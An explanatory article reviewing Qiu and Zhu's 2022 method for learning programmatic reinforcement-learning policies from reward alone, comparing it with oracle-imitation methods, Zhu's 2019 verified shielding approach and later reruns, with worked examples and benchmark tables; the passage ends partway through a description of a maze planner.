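# Qiu and Zhu's "Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles" (ICLR 2022)

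## Why write a policy as a program, and how the 2019 method copied a neural network

In programmatic reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error and ends up as a short computer program instead of the usual neural network. Qiu and Zhu's *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles* (2022) describes a way to find such a program from reward alone. Most earlier methods trained a neural network first and then copied it into a program. Zhu co-wrote a paper on one of these methods, which appeared in 2019 at the programming-languages conference PLDI.

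At each step in reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. For a walking robot, the state might include joint angles and speeds, and the action might be the torque on each motor.

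Over the past decade, the policy has usually been a neural network, made of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections with adjustable weights. One network in the 2019 paper only balances a pendulum, yet its two hidden layers of 240 and 200 units give it roughly 49,000 weights. A programmatic policy is a short program in a small, fixed language, which typically offers simple formulas over the observations, such as weighted sums, and if-then-else branches that choose which formula to use.

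One reason to write a policy as a program is that people can read it. A user can step through a few conditions and trace the branch behind a decision. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) makes this argument for programs that choose scheduling rules, but leaves studies with human readers to future work.

The other reason to write a policy as a program is to make it easier to prove things about. Testing covers only the situations someone tried, while a verification tool can prove a property for every state in a region. For neural policies, these tools work best when checking a single decision, which Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call the most mature part of the field in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Proofs about how a policy and its environment interact over many steps still scale badly. A short program helps because the tool has far less to analyze.

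### Learning from an oracle

Searching directly for a good program is hard because a small change to a branch can change behaviour abruptly, and scoring each candidate takes many simulated runs. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) avoided this by having the program imitate an oracle, which is an already trained policy, usually a neural network. They first trained a network to drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. Their algorithm then generated variations on a current program and kept the one whose actions were closest to the network's on a stored set of driving histories. It drove a lap with that program, labelled the situations along the way with the network's actions, and added them to the set. It repeated these steps until the reward stopped improving.

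The resulting program lapped the easier of two tracks in 1:01.56, against 54.27 seconds for the network, and the harder one in 2:38.87, against 1:49.66. A search without the oracle produced a program that took 2:07.09 on the easier track, and in twelve hours it found no program that could finish the harder one.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, copied networks into decision trees, which are programs made of nested threshold tests. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeatedly runs the current tree, records the oracle's action for each state the tree reaches, and retrains on all the data collected so far. It also uses the oracle's estimate of the future reward after each possible action to give more weight in training to states where a wrong action would lose more reward.

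A VIPER tree with 769 nodes achieved a perfect score at Atari Pong, using seven numbers that describe the game instead of the screen image. Computing how large a disturbance the tree could tolerate took under 2.9 seconds for each of five game states. For a neural network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of those states and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth. The tree's size does weaken the other motive for using a program, which is that people can read it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) grants that the rules behind a VIPER tree's action can always be computed, but says that a person cannot work through a deep tree unaided.

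### The distillation gap

Qiu and Zhu object to copying because of the distillation gap, the performance lost when a program imitates an oracle. A large network can represent behaviour that no short program can, so the program has to differ from the oracle somewhere. Imitation selects the program that differs least overall, but a program that resembles the oracle less may earn more reward.

Bastani and colleagues had already constructed a small case in which exactly this happens. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. Near the left end, a step down leads to a prize worth T. At the right end lies a prize worth T − α, where α is between 0 and 1. The oracle walks left and steps down. Suppose that the only programs available are "always left" and "always right":

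- "Always left" matches the oracle in every state but one, the state where it should step down. It earns nothing.
- "Always right" contradicts the oracle everywhere except at the right end. It earns T − α, almost the full prize.

Choosing a program by counting agreements therefore means choosing the worthless one. VIPER's weighting fixes this example because it weights the single mistake by the loss of the whole prize. But it does not make copying optimal in general. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than those from plain imitation, still fall short of the best trade-off between size and performance. On some tasks, such as Pong, copying loses no performance. The size of the gap depends on the task and on the language the program is written in. Qiu and Zhu's measurements are given with their results below.

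The argument also covers only which programs exist, not whether a search guided by reward alone can find the better one. The racing results gave some reason to doubt that it can.

### The 2019 method

In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) used imitation in a way that the distillation gap hardly affects. They wanted to leave a neural network in control of a machine and still guarantee that the machine never enters an unsafe state. Existing verifiers could not handle the network over an unlimited time, so the team derived a simple program from the network, proved the program safe, and used it to override the network when necessary.

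The method needs a model of the machine, consisting of an equation for how the state changes under each action, a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states. It also needs a template for the program. In the benchmarks, the template is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant, with the weights θ unspecified.

The algorithm chooses θ by running the program in simulation and scoring each state it reaches. A safe state's score is the negative of the distance between the program's action and the network's, while an unsafe state gets a large fixed penalty. The algorithm looks for the θ with the highest total score, so the program stays close to the network except where doing so would lead to an unsafe state.

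The search for θ is random and needs no derivatives. It starts from θ = 0 and repeats one step:

1. Draw a random direction δ from a Gaussian distribution.
2. Run the program with parameters θ + νδ and again with θ − νδ, where ν is a small positive number, and call the two scores d₊ and d₋.
3. Replace θ by θ + α · [(d₊ − d₋)/ν] · δ, where α sets the step size.

If the first set of parameters scores higher, θ moves along δ. If the second does, θ moves the other way.

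Good scores in simulation prove nothing about the runs that nobody simulated. For a proof, the method looks for a barrier certificate, a polynomial E over the states that meets three conditions:

1. E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
2. E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s.
3. E(s′) − E(s) ≤ 0 whenever the program takes the system from s to s′ in one step.

The system starts with E at or below zero and no step can raise E, so it can never reach a state where E is positive, which includes every unsafe state. The region where E(s) ≤ 0 is called an inductive invariant because a system inside it stays inside under the program's control. The user sets a maximum degree for the polynomial (four in the main experiments), and a standard solver searches for the coefficients. If the solver finds none, the program may still be safe.

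One formula often cannot cover all the starting states. When a proof fails, the algorithm halves the range of starting states around a sampled point and tries again, until it has a formula with a proven invariant. It then looks for a starting state that no invariant covers yet and repeats the process there. Each round adds a branch to the program, with the invariant as its condition. For the Duffing oscillator, a textbook nonlinear system with position x and velocity y, the first formula was 0.39x − 1.41y. Its invariant did not cover the starting state (2.249, 2), so the algorithm added a second formula, 0.88x − 2.34y, which covered the rest. The loop is not guaranteed to terminate, but it succeeded on all the paper's benchmarks.

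The finished program acts as a shield. Before each action, the shield uses the model to predict where the network's action would lead. If the predicted state is inside the invariant, the shield allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes the program's action, which the third condition guarantees will keep the system inside the invariant. These guarantees hold for the model, which approximates the real dynamics with polynomials and short time steps but can allow for bounded disturbances.

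### The pendulum

The paper's running example is an inverted pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω. The controller pushes it to keep it upright. Under a loose first limit, which treats the pendulum as fallen at 90 degrees, the search produced a one-line program:

return −12.05η − 5.87ω

With η = 0.1 and ω = 0.2, for example, the program returns about −2.38. If the pendulum leans right and is moving right, both terms are negative, so the program pushes it left. Under this limit, the shield never had to override the network.

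Zhu and colleagues then tightened the limits on both variables to 30 degrees, as a Segway-like vehicle might require. Without retraining the network, they synthesised a new program and invariant, and simulated 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. Without the shield, the network entered the unsafe region 41 times. The shield prevented all 41 violations and overrode 414 of the 5 million decisions, or 0.00828 per cent.

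Another experiment set the angle limit at 23 degrees, and its program needed three branches. Each branch condition is a fourth-degree polynomial with twelve or thirteen terms, and some coefficients have six digits. A proof tool can handle this program easily, but a person learns much less from reading it than from reading the one-line program.

### Results on fifteen systems

The table gives results for all fifteen benchmarks, again over 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. Failures are safety violations by the network alone. Overhead is the running time the shield adds. The last two columns give the average number of steps until the system settles, so lower is better.

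| Benchmark | Variables | Failures | Overrides | Overhead | Shielded network | Program alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Satellite | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.37% | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| DC motor | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.03% | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Tape | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.63% | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Magnetic pointer | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.92% | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| Suspension | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8.71% | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Biology (blood glucose) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5.23% | 2464 | 2599 |
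| Data-centre cooling | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.69% | 14.6 | 40.1 |
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.41% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum (23° limit) | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1912.6 |
| Self-driving | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 8.65% | 375.3 | 643.5 |
| 4-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.17% | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
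| Oscillator | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1135.3 |

Eight of the fifteen networks failed at least once, and the shield prevented every failure. The paper's introduction slightly understates the overhead when it puts it at less than a few per cent, since the median in the table is 5.23 per cent. In the hard case, the oscillator, the network kept returning to the edge of the safe region, and about a quarter of the overrides were unnecessary. Marzari and colleagues write that shielding has so far worked mainly in small, discrete domains. The systems tested here are continuous, but twelve of them have four variables or fewer.

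A shield is also faster to replace than a network. When Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, a larger network trained on the original pendulum failed 77 times. Synthesising a new shield took 581 seconds and removed the failures, while training a network of that size took at least 1,500 seconds.

### Two different jobs for the program

The program alone settles more slowly than the shielded network on every benchmark, and takes more than twice as long on data-centre cooling, cart-pole and self-driving. This is tolerable for a shield, because the network makes nearly all the decisions and the program only has to be safe when it overrides the network. Imitation also helps, because a program that resembles the network is less likely to override it needlessly.

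In the 2022 method, the program is the controller. On the robot tasks it calls pretrained neural networks for basic skills such as "move up", but the program determines how to combine them at every step. Any performance lost in copying an oracle would therefore reduce performance on the task.

The 2019 paper reports an attempt to train a linear pendulum program directly, without the oracle, with its actions limited to the range from −1 to 1. Neither reinforcement learning nor random search produced a safe program despite much tuning, whereas imitating the network quickly did. Qiu and Zhu returned to direct training with a different search and with reward as the only goal. Formal verification followed in a 2023 paper.

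The 2022 paper does not directly compare Zhu's two approaches. It does not cite the 2019 paper, and its oracle-guided baselines are the methods of Verma and colleagues and of Bastani and colleagues. Its comparisons therefore apply only to those two groups' ways of copying a neural network, which lack the 2019 method's safety penalty and shield.

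## How the 2022 method learns a program's structure and parameters together

Learning a program from reward alone requires choosing both its architecture (the arrangement of branches and the kind of controller in each) and its numerical parameters. Training the architectures separately could take millions of simulated steps apiece, so Qiu and Zhu train one model that contains all of them and extract a single program at the end. They train the model with gradients, so its output must change smoothly with every parameter.

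### The language

Two rules define the programs:

E ::= C | if B then C else E

B ::= θc + θ · X ≥ 0

The vertical bar means "or". A program E is either a controller C, which computes an action, or a test B with a single controller to run if the test passes and another program to run if it fails. That other program can contain another test, and so on. X is the list of inputs. The test multiplies each input by a parameter, adds the results and a constant, and checks whether the total is at least zero.

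There are three kinds of controller. One is the affine controller, which is either a constant or a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, like the one-line pendulum program of 2019.

An ensemble controller blends the pretrained skill networks, or primitives. With primitives π₁ to π_N, it outputs q₁π₁(s) + … + q_Nπ_N(s), where

qᵢ = exp(θᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ/T)

This formula, a softmax, turns any list of parameters into positive shares that add up to one. The temperature T controls how strongly the largest parameter dominates. Qiu and Zhu set T to 0.25, so with two primitives a lead of 0.74 in θ produces shares of 95 and 5 per cent. At T = 1 the same lead would produce 68 and 32 per cent. (They use a variant called Gumbel-softmax, which also adds random noise.)

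The programs for the robot tasks use ensemble controllers. For the four-legged Ant robot, the tests use a few features, such as the robot's position and goal, while the primitives compute motor torques from the robot's own observations. Qiu and Zhu trained each of the four Ant primitives for a million steps in an empty space with no maze or target. None of these networks is therefore an oracle for the task, but the program depends on them for every movement.

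A PID controller is a standard engineering device for holding a system at a target. It adds three terms, each with its own learned multipliers: the current distance from the target, the sum of recent distances (over the latest five states, for example) and the latest change in the state. Qiu and Zhu could not train a single PID controller to swing a hanging pendulum up and balance it. They succeeded with a program that uses one test to switch between a constant torque of 2.39, which swings the pendulum up, and a PID controller, which holds it upright.

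### Soft branches

An ordinary if-then-else jumps from one action to another, which gives a derivative nothing to follow. Qiu and Zhu replace it with a soft branch, which blends both sides:

output = σ(b) · (then action) + (1 − σ(b)) · (else action)

Here b is the total the test computes, and σ(b) = 1/(1 + e^(−b)) is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at b = 0.

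Their program for MountainCar, a standard exercise, is short enough to work through by hand. A car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to climb out directly, so it has to rock back and forth to build up momentum. It earns more reward if it uses less energy. The learned program is:

if 0.1 · position + 128.1 · velocity + 0.88 > 0 then 0.92 else −0.95

Suppose the position is −0.5 and the velocity is 0.01. The total b is −0.05 + 1.281 + 0.88, or about 2.11, and σ(2.11) is 0.892. The program outputs 0.892 × 0.92 − 0.108 × 0.95, or about 0.72. A hard branch would output 0.92. The table shows the same calculation for other velocities at the same position.

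| Velocity | b | Weight of "then" side | Soft output | Hard output |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.04 | 5.95 | 0.997 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 2.11 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| −0.02 | −1.73 | 0.15 | −0.67 | −0.95 |

Qiu and Zhu summarise the program as pushing forward when the car moves forward and backward when it moves backward. That is nearly right, but at this position the test changes sign at a velocity of about −0.0065, so a car at rest gets a gentle push forward.

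Blending the branches lets the algorithm use derivatives to tell whether a small change to a constant helps. If the algorithm raises the constant 0.88 by 0.1 with a hard branch, the action stays the same in most states and flips from −0.95 to 0.92 in a few. With the soft branch, the output at velocity 0.01 rises by about 0.017. Qiu and Zhu keep the sigmoids in the finished program, so its "if" still blends the branches.

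### The derivation tree

Soft branches make the parameters of one program trainable. To make the choice between programs trainable too, the method uses a derivation tree, a single differentiable model that contains every program the grammar allows up to a depth limit (six in the main experiments).

At the root, the unfinished program E can become either a controller or a branch. The tree computes both and takes a weighted average of their outputs, using a softmax over two trainable architecture weights. The "else" side of the branch is another unfinished program, so it has the same two options, with their own weights.

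Take a small invented case with at most two tests. The root gives 0.4 to "one controller" and 0.6 to "branch", and the next choice splits 0.5/0.5. In any state, the tree then outputs

0.4 · C₁ + 0.6 · [σ₁C₂ + (1 − σ₁) · (0.5 · C₃ + 0.5 · (σ₂C₄ + (1 − σ₂)C₅))]

where C₁ to C₅ are the actions that the five controllers compute, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the sigmoid weights of the two tests. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, a paper that reruns the method and proposes a variant, stress that this formula contains two different kinds of weight. The sigmoid weights change with the state, as they would in any program with branches. The shares 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 are the same in every state, and they express how strongly the training favours each structure.

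The idea comes from the automatic design of neural networks. Earlier searches for a good image-recognition network tried thousands of candidates, and two of the best-known took 2,000 and 3,150 GPU-days. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, put every candidate operation into one large network, weighted the operations with a softmax, trained the weights by gradient descent, and then kept the operations with the largest weights. This cut the search to a few GPU-days with comparable accuracy.

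In 2021 Cui and Zhu, in *Differentiable Synthesis of Program Architectures*, applied the idea to programs. They replaced the list of network operations with the rules of a grammar and used the same sigmoid branches. Their programs learned from labelled examples to classify recorded sequences, such as the movements of two mice. The 2022 method keeps this construction but learns from reward.

### Training in two alternating steps

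The agent draws its action from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution whose mean is the tree's output. Separate parameters set the spread. This randomness makes the agent try actions close to the tree's output, and the results show which way to adjust that output.

After a batch of 50 runs, the algorithm estimates the advantage A(s, a) of each action, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. It then looks for new parameters that maximise the average of

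[π_new(s, a) / π_old(s, a)] · A(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability density of taking action a in state s. The ratio rewards the new policy for making good actions more likely and bad ones less likely.

These advantage estimates describe the old policy, so they become unreliable if the policy changes much. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a standard algorithm, therefore limits each update. It keeps the average KL divergence, which measures how much the old and new action distributions differ, at or below 0.01. For a one-dimensional action with a fixed spread, this lets the mean action move by roughly 0.14 standard deviations.

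Each round of training has two updates of this kind:

1. Hold the architecture weights w fixed and improve the program parameters θ, which are the numbers in the tests and controllers.
2. Hold the new θ fixed and improve w.

The rounds continue until the reward stops rising. The alternation matters because the two sets of numbers depend on each other. A structure gets a large share only once its parameters work reasonably well, and the parameters of a structure with a tiny share hardly affect the reward.

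Qiu and Zhu call this bilevel optimization, the term Liu and colleagues use for DARTS. In DARTS, though, the two levels have different objectives: the network weights are fitted to one set of images, and the architecture is optimized to do well on another. Both steps of the 2022 method maximise the same reward objective, so it is closer to alternating between structure and parameters in a single optimization problem.

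### Extraction, and what it can discard

The trained tree is a weighted average of programs, so it can't be read as a single program. Extraction starts at the root, keeps the option with the larger weight, then moves to the next open choice and repeats until one program remains. This program keeps its parameters from the tree, and TRPO trains them further with the structure fixed. Qiu and Zhu call the result π-PRL. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, discard the network weights learned during the search and train the chosen network from scratch.

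The invented tree shows what can go wrong. It contains three programs:

| Program | Share of the tree |
|---|---:|
| One controller | 0.4 |
| One test, two controllers | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Two tests, three controllers | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |

The single controller has the largest share, 0.4, but extraction discards it at the root because the other option there has a weight of 0.6. The next choice is a tie, and either option leads to a program that had a share of only 0.3.

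Extraction can therefore change behaviour abruptly. In a state where the first test clearly fails, for example, the single controller might output 1, the program with one test −1 and the program with two tests 0.5. The tree's weighted average is then 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.25, a gentle push forward. If extraction keeps the program with one test, the output becomes −1. Training optimised that program only for its contribution to the average, not for performing well alone. Some of what the tree learned survives, because both branching programs share the first test and its "then" controller.

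Hu and colleagues describe π-PRL's extraction slightly differently. In their account of the procedure, the algorithm picks the program depth with the highest overall probability, which in this example would select the single controller. That still discards 0.6 of the tree. They also derive a formula for the effect on performance, in a version of the tree that mixes action probabilities instead of actions:

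change in performance = 1/(1 − γ) · E[m · (Q_keep − Q_del)]

Here m is the share of the deleted programs, Q_keep and Q_del are the average future rewards from following the kept and the deleted programs' actions in a given state, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. Extraction does little harm if one program already holds nearly all of the share, because m is then close to zero. It can even help if the deleted programs were worse. It is risky when the shares are still spread widely over programs that all contribute, and Hu and colleagues measured large losses on several tasks.

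In earlier work, Cui and Zhu had warned that architecture weights can be a poor guide to a program's quality, because programs that share parts of the tree adapt to one another. They therefore kept two options at each choice and searched among the remaining programs, retraining during the search. On the mouse data, the search reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.458, compared with 0.272 for greedy extraction. On basketball data, the scores were 0.945 and 0.808. The search took roughly three to four times as long as greedy extraction.

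The 2022 method goes back to greedy extraction and relies on the final training to recover the lost performance. One possible reason is that retraining each candidate would require new simulated runs instead of another pass over stored data. But the final training only adjusts parameters, so it can't restore a branch that the task needs if extraction has removed it.

### How large the search really is

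Qiu and Zhu give an upper bound of O((km)^d) operations for evaluating the tree once, where k is the number of grammar rules, m is the largest number of unfinished parts in any rule, and d is the depth of the tree. Even if we count only the two rules for E, k is 2 and m is 3, because the branch rule has three unfinished parts (B, C and E). At depth six, (km)^d is then 6⁶, or 46,656.

The grammar implies far fewer possible structures, though this is an inference from its rules and not a claim in the paper. Only the "else" side can grow, so every program is a single chain of tests. Ensemble controllers have only one form, so choosing an architecture for them means choosing the number of branches. Hu and colleagues note the equivalent for their own version of the language, in which a program's depth fixes its path through the tree. With a depth limit of six, their tree contains six programs.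 Each affine or PID controller can be either a full formula or a constant, which would give 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 126 architectures for chains of up to six controllers.

On the Ant tasks, Qiu and Zhu's tree takes 2.3 milliseconds to compute an action, and a single program of depth six takes 1.9. The tree saves time partly by calling each primitive once per step and reusing its output throughout.

Six architectures are few enough to train one by one, though the tree may still need fewer simulated steps than six separate runs. The robot experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well the method would work with a large space of structures. Cui and Zhu's language for classification has ten rules, and several of them leave two or three parts to fill in. On one of their four datasets, the full tree ran out of memory, so they had to build it in stages and prune unlikely options at each stage.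 Qiu and Zhu suggest a similar remedy for larger languages but leave it to future work.

The chain shape also restricts what a program can express. For example, no chain with hard tests and constant outputs, however long, can exactly reproduce a rule that outputs 1 when position and velocity have the same sign and −1 when their signs differ. The first test would have to split off a half-plane of states that all need the same action, and no such half-plane exists. A grammar that allowed branches on both sides of a test could express this rule with three tests.

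### Repetition without loops

The language has no loops, which programmers normally use to repeat something until a condition changes. Qiu and Zhu reply that the repetition comes from the environment. The agent runs the whole program at every step, so when a similar state recurs, the same test passes and the same controller acts. The MountainCar program rocks the car back and forth this way.

Qiu and Zhu tested the argument on two tasks that Inala and colleagues had designed in 2020 for policies with repeating behaviour. In Car, the agent drives out of a parking space without hitting the neighbouring cars. In QuadPO, it steers a simulated quadcopter through an obstacle course that is twice as long in testing as in training. Programs with affine controllers arrived safely in 100 per cent of 500 test runs on Car, against 82.6 per cent for a neural network trained directly with TRPO. On QuadPO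 the figures were 85.6 and 69.6 per cent. These programs can evidently repeat a behaviour without loops, and for longer than they did in training. Qiu and Zhu could not run Inala and colleagues' state-machine policies, which do loop, because the code was unavailable, so it is unknown whether loops would have done better.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) agree in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* that the parking task needs no loop, provided that the observation includes the agent's last action. Without it, the observation may not show whether a car halfway through a manoeuvre was going forwards or backwards.

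Their own retest of the parking task does not include π-PRL, and every method it tested scored much lower. State-machine programs solved 16 per cent of the test cases and neural networks 18 per cent, and only two of 30 state-machine programs solved all 100 cases. Qiu and Zhu's neural network scored 82.6 per cent, so the two set-ups probably differ in difficulty, which makes the perfect score on Car hard to compare with these results.

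Feedback from the environment cannot replace loops when two situations look the same but call for different actions. *Reward-Guided Synthesis of Intelligent Agents with Control Structures* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that must pick up a key in one room and put it down on top of another key in the next. If the robot observes only that a key is present, it cannot tell whether to pick up a key or put one down. Two loops in sequence solve this, because the position in the program records which stage the robot has reached.

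ReGuS, a system Qiu and Zhu helped develop, generates programs with "while" loops, conditionals, sequences of steps and calls to previously learned procedures. One of its programs cleans a simulated house. An inner loop makes the robot follow the wall until it finds a piece of rubbish, and an outer loop repeats this for the next piece.

ReGuS also learns from reward alone but does not use the derivation tree. One search chooses a skeleton of loops with empty bodies. A second search fills in the bodies, and the highest reward it finds guides the next choice of skeleton. ReGuS adds a conditional only when the robot reaches a state that the program does not yet handle. Cui and colleagues report that it clearly outperformed reinforcement learning and other program-synthesis methods on driving, maze and object-handling tasks that give a reward only at the end or at a few critical steps. However,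 the user has to supply the conditions a program can test, such as "the way ahead is clear", whereas the 2022 method learns its own tests from numerical inputs.

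## Results on control benchmarks, and a 2026 rerun

Qiu and Zhu ran their main experiments on four tasks in a physics simulator. In Ant Cross Maze, the four-legged Ant starts at the bottom of a cross-shaped maze and has to reach one of three goals, which the simulator picks at random for each run. Ant Random Goal has no maze, and the goal is a random point within five units of the start. In HalfCheetah Hurdle, a two-legged robot has to clear three hurdles on its way to a target. In Pusher, a robot arm has to push a cylinder to a fixed spot.

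The score is the final distance to the goal divided by the starting distance, averaged over 10 training runs with different random seeds. A score near 1 means failure. A successful run scores above 0 because the agent only has to enter a region around the goal. In Ant Cross Maze, the goals lie 8.5 to 12 units from the start and have a radius of 1, so an Ant at the edge of its goal scores between 0.08 and 0.12.

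The main baseline is Composition-SAC, a neural method that Qureshi and colleagues published in 2020. It uses the same pretrained primitives as the programs but blends them with a recurrent neural network. The last two columns of the table show results for programs that imitate Composition-SAC and for programs that use affine controllers instead of primitives.

| Task | π-PRL | Composition-SAC | Imitating program | Affine program |
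|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant Cross Maze | 0.10 ± 0.06 | 0.11 ± 0.05 | 0.33 ± 0.16 | 0.87 ± 0.03 |
| Ant Random Goal | 0.14 ± 0.04 | 0.12 ± 0.02 | 0.42 ± 0.22 | 0.95 ± 0.06 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.43 ± 0.22 | 0.67 ± 0.24 | 0.57 ± 0.13 |
| Pusher | 0.09 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.06 | 0.26 ± 0.17 | 0.36 ± 0.13 |

π-PRL and Composition-SAC perform about equally on the two Ant tasks, where the differences are smaller than the spread between seeds. π-PRL is somewhat better on Pusher and far better on HalfCheetah Hurdle. Ordinary neural networks trained with TRPO or PPO, a similar algorithm, failed to reach the goals.

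A very simple program is enough for the big win on HalfCheetah Hurdle. One successful program is a fixed mix of 95 per cent "forward" and 5 per cent "jump", with no conditional tests, so it ignores where the hurdles are. Composition-SAC's network could produce the same mix, which suggests that its score of 0.43 comes from a failure of training rather than a limit on what the network can represent.

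### What the search costs

The next table gives the simulated steps, in millions. "From scratch" means training the architecture that π-PRL found, starting from new parameters. The last column is the total for pretraining the primitives, and the two Ant tasks share the same primitives.

| Task | Search | Final training | From scratch | Primitives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant Cross Maze | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
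| Ant Random Goal | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pusher | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 1.0 |

On three of the tasks, searching for an architecture and then training it took fewer steps than training the same architecture from scratch. Qiu and Zhu attribute this to the tree having many more parameters than it needs, which makes it easier to train. On Ant Cross Maze, the full method took twice as many steps as training from scratch, but training from scratch requires already knowing the right architecture. If each of the six possible architectures took 4 million steps, trying them all would take 24 million, compared with 8 million for the method.

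Composition-SAC learned from fewer steps than the tree did. Qiu and Zhu partly attribute this to its training algorithm, SAC, which reuses old data, while TRPO needs fresh runs for every update. The depth limit made little difference, as scores on any one task differed by at most 0.03 across limits of five, six and seven.

### The measured distillation gap

Qiu and Zhu trained the imitating programs with the 2018 method applied earlier to driving in TORCS, using the Composition-SAC networks as oracles. The programs scored worse than their oracles on every task, for example 0.33 against 0.11 on Ant Cross Maze. There the oracle reached one of the three goals more reliably than the others, and the imitating program exaggerated this bias. When the target was the goal straight ahead, the program sometimes walked to the goal on the right.

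Qiu and Zhu also compared the methods on eight standard control tasks, using affine controllers and no primitives. The figures are total rewards, so higher is better.

| Task | Oracle-free program | Imitating program | VIPER tree | Neural oracle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah | 10,773 | 3,569 | 2,810 | 14,627 |
| Ant | 5,680 | 4,875 | 3,504 | 5,786 |
| Walker2d | 5,178 | 3,672 | 1,714 | 4,752 |
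| Hopper | 3,535 | 1,646 | 2,995 | 3,634 |
| Swimmer | 340 | 335 | 334 | 335 |
| BipedalWalker | 274 | 273 | 252 | 287 |
| Reacher | −5.05 | −5.79 | −4.79 | −5.01 |
| Pendulum | −144 | −146 | −149 | −146 |

The oracle-free programs beat the imitating programs on all eight tasks, though VIPER's tree did best on Reacher. The imitating program earned 76 per cent less reward than the oracle on HalfCheetah, but no less on Swimmer or Pendulum. The program that learned from reward made up most of the loss on HalfCheetah, but still earned 26 per cent less than the network.

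These figures are averages of three repeats, and Qiu and Zhu don't report the spread, so the margins on Swimmer, BipedalWalker and Pendulum mean little. They also ran the baselines themselves and gave the imitating programs soft branches to make the comparison fairer, but the decision trees kept hard tests.

In 2026 Hu and colleagues independently measured the gap between PPO networks, used as oracles, and VIPER trees at most six levels deep. The tree matched the network on CartPole and MountainCar. On LunarLander, a landing task, the tree scored 164 and the network 283. On DoorKey, where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, the tree scored 0.55 and the network 0.97.

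Verma, Le and colleagues had already tried to narrow the gap with PROPEL, a method they introduced in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019). PROPEL adds a neural network's output to that of a program and trains the network while the program stays fixed. It then finds a new program that imitates the sum, and repeats. Each new program therefore imitates an improved version of the previous one instead of an unrelated network. Verma, Le and colleagues reported significant improvements over plain imitation in three domains, including TORCS. Qiu and Zhu found no significant improvement with their own implementation and left PROPEL out of their tables. The two papers used different tasks, so the disagreement could come from the tasks or the implementation.

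### The role of the primitives

In their introduction, Qiu and Zhu describe their method as working "without needing any oracles or pretraining". This is true of the affine programs on the eight standard tasks, but the programs for the four robot tasks call pretrained primitives.

Qiu and Zhu trained each primitive with SAC and a hand-designed reward. The reward for an Ant primitive favors speed in one direction and staying healthy, and penalizes effort and contact forces. The reward for the HalfCheetah's "jump" primitive is based mainly on upward speed. Each HalfCheetah and Pusher primitive took half a million steps to train, and each Ant primitive took a million. On HalfCheetah Hurdle, Pusher and Ant Random Goal, pretraining took more steps than everything that followed, although other tasks can reuse the primitives.

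Without primitives, the programs scored 0.87 and 0.95 on the Ant tasks, so the robot ended almost as far from its goal as it started. The affine programs apparently could not learn to walk and navigate at the same time. Walking alone was probably not the problem, since an affine program earned 5,680 on the standard Ant task, close to the network's 5,786.

Good primitives can reduce the need for a complex program, as the fixed mix on HalfCheetah Hurdle shows. One of the Pusher programs has three branches, but only the first is active in the situations that Qiu and Zhu plotted, and they remark that the others could probably be removed. The Ant tasks better test whether the method can learn useful branches, because the right direction depends on where the goal is. On those tasks, π-PRL matched but did not beat the neural method.

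### Planning for longer tasks

In some mazes, distance to the goal is a misleading reward. In a ⊃-shaped maze, the Ant has to walk away from the goal to get round a wall. For this task and two others, Qiu and Zhu added a planner:

1. An expert draws a coarse grid over the map and marks the walls, the start and the goal.
2. The expert writes rules for the abstract actions. The Ant can move one cell in any direction, including diagonally, unless a wall blocks the way.
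3. A constraint solver, Z3, looks for a one-step plan, then a two-step plan, and so on until it finds one that reaches the goal. The result is a shortest plan.
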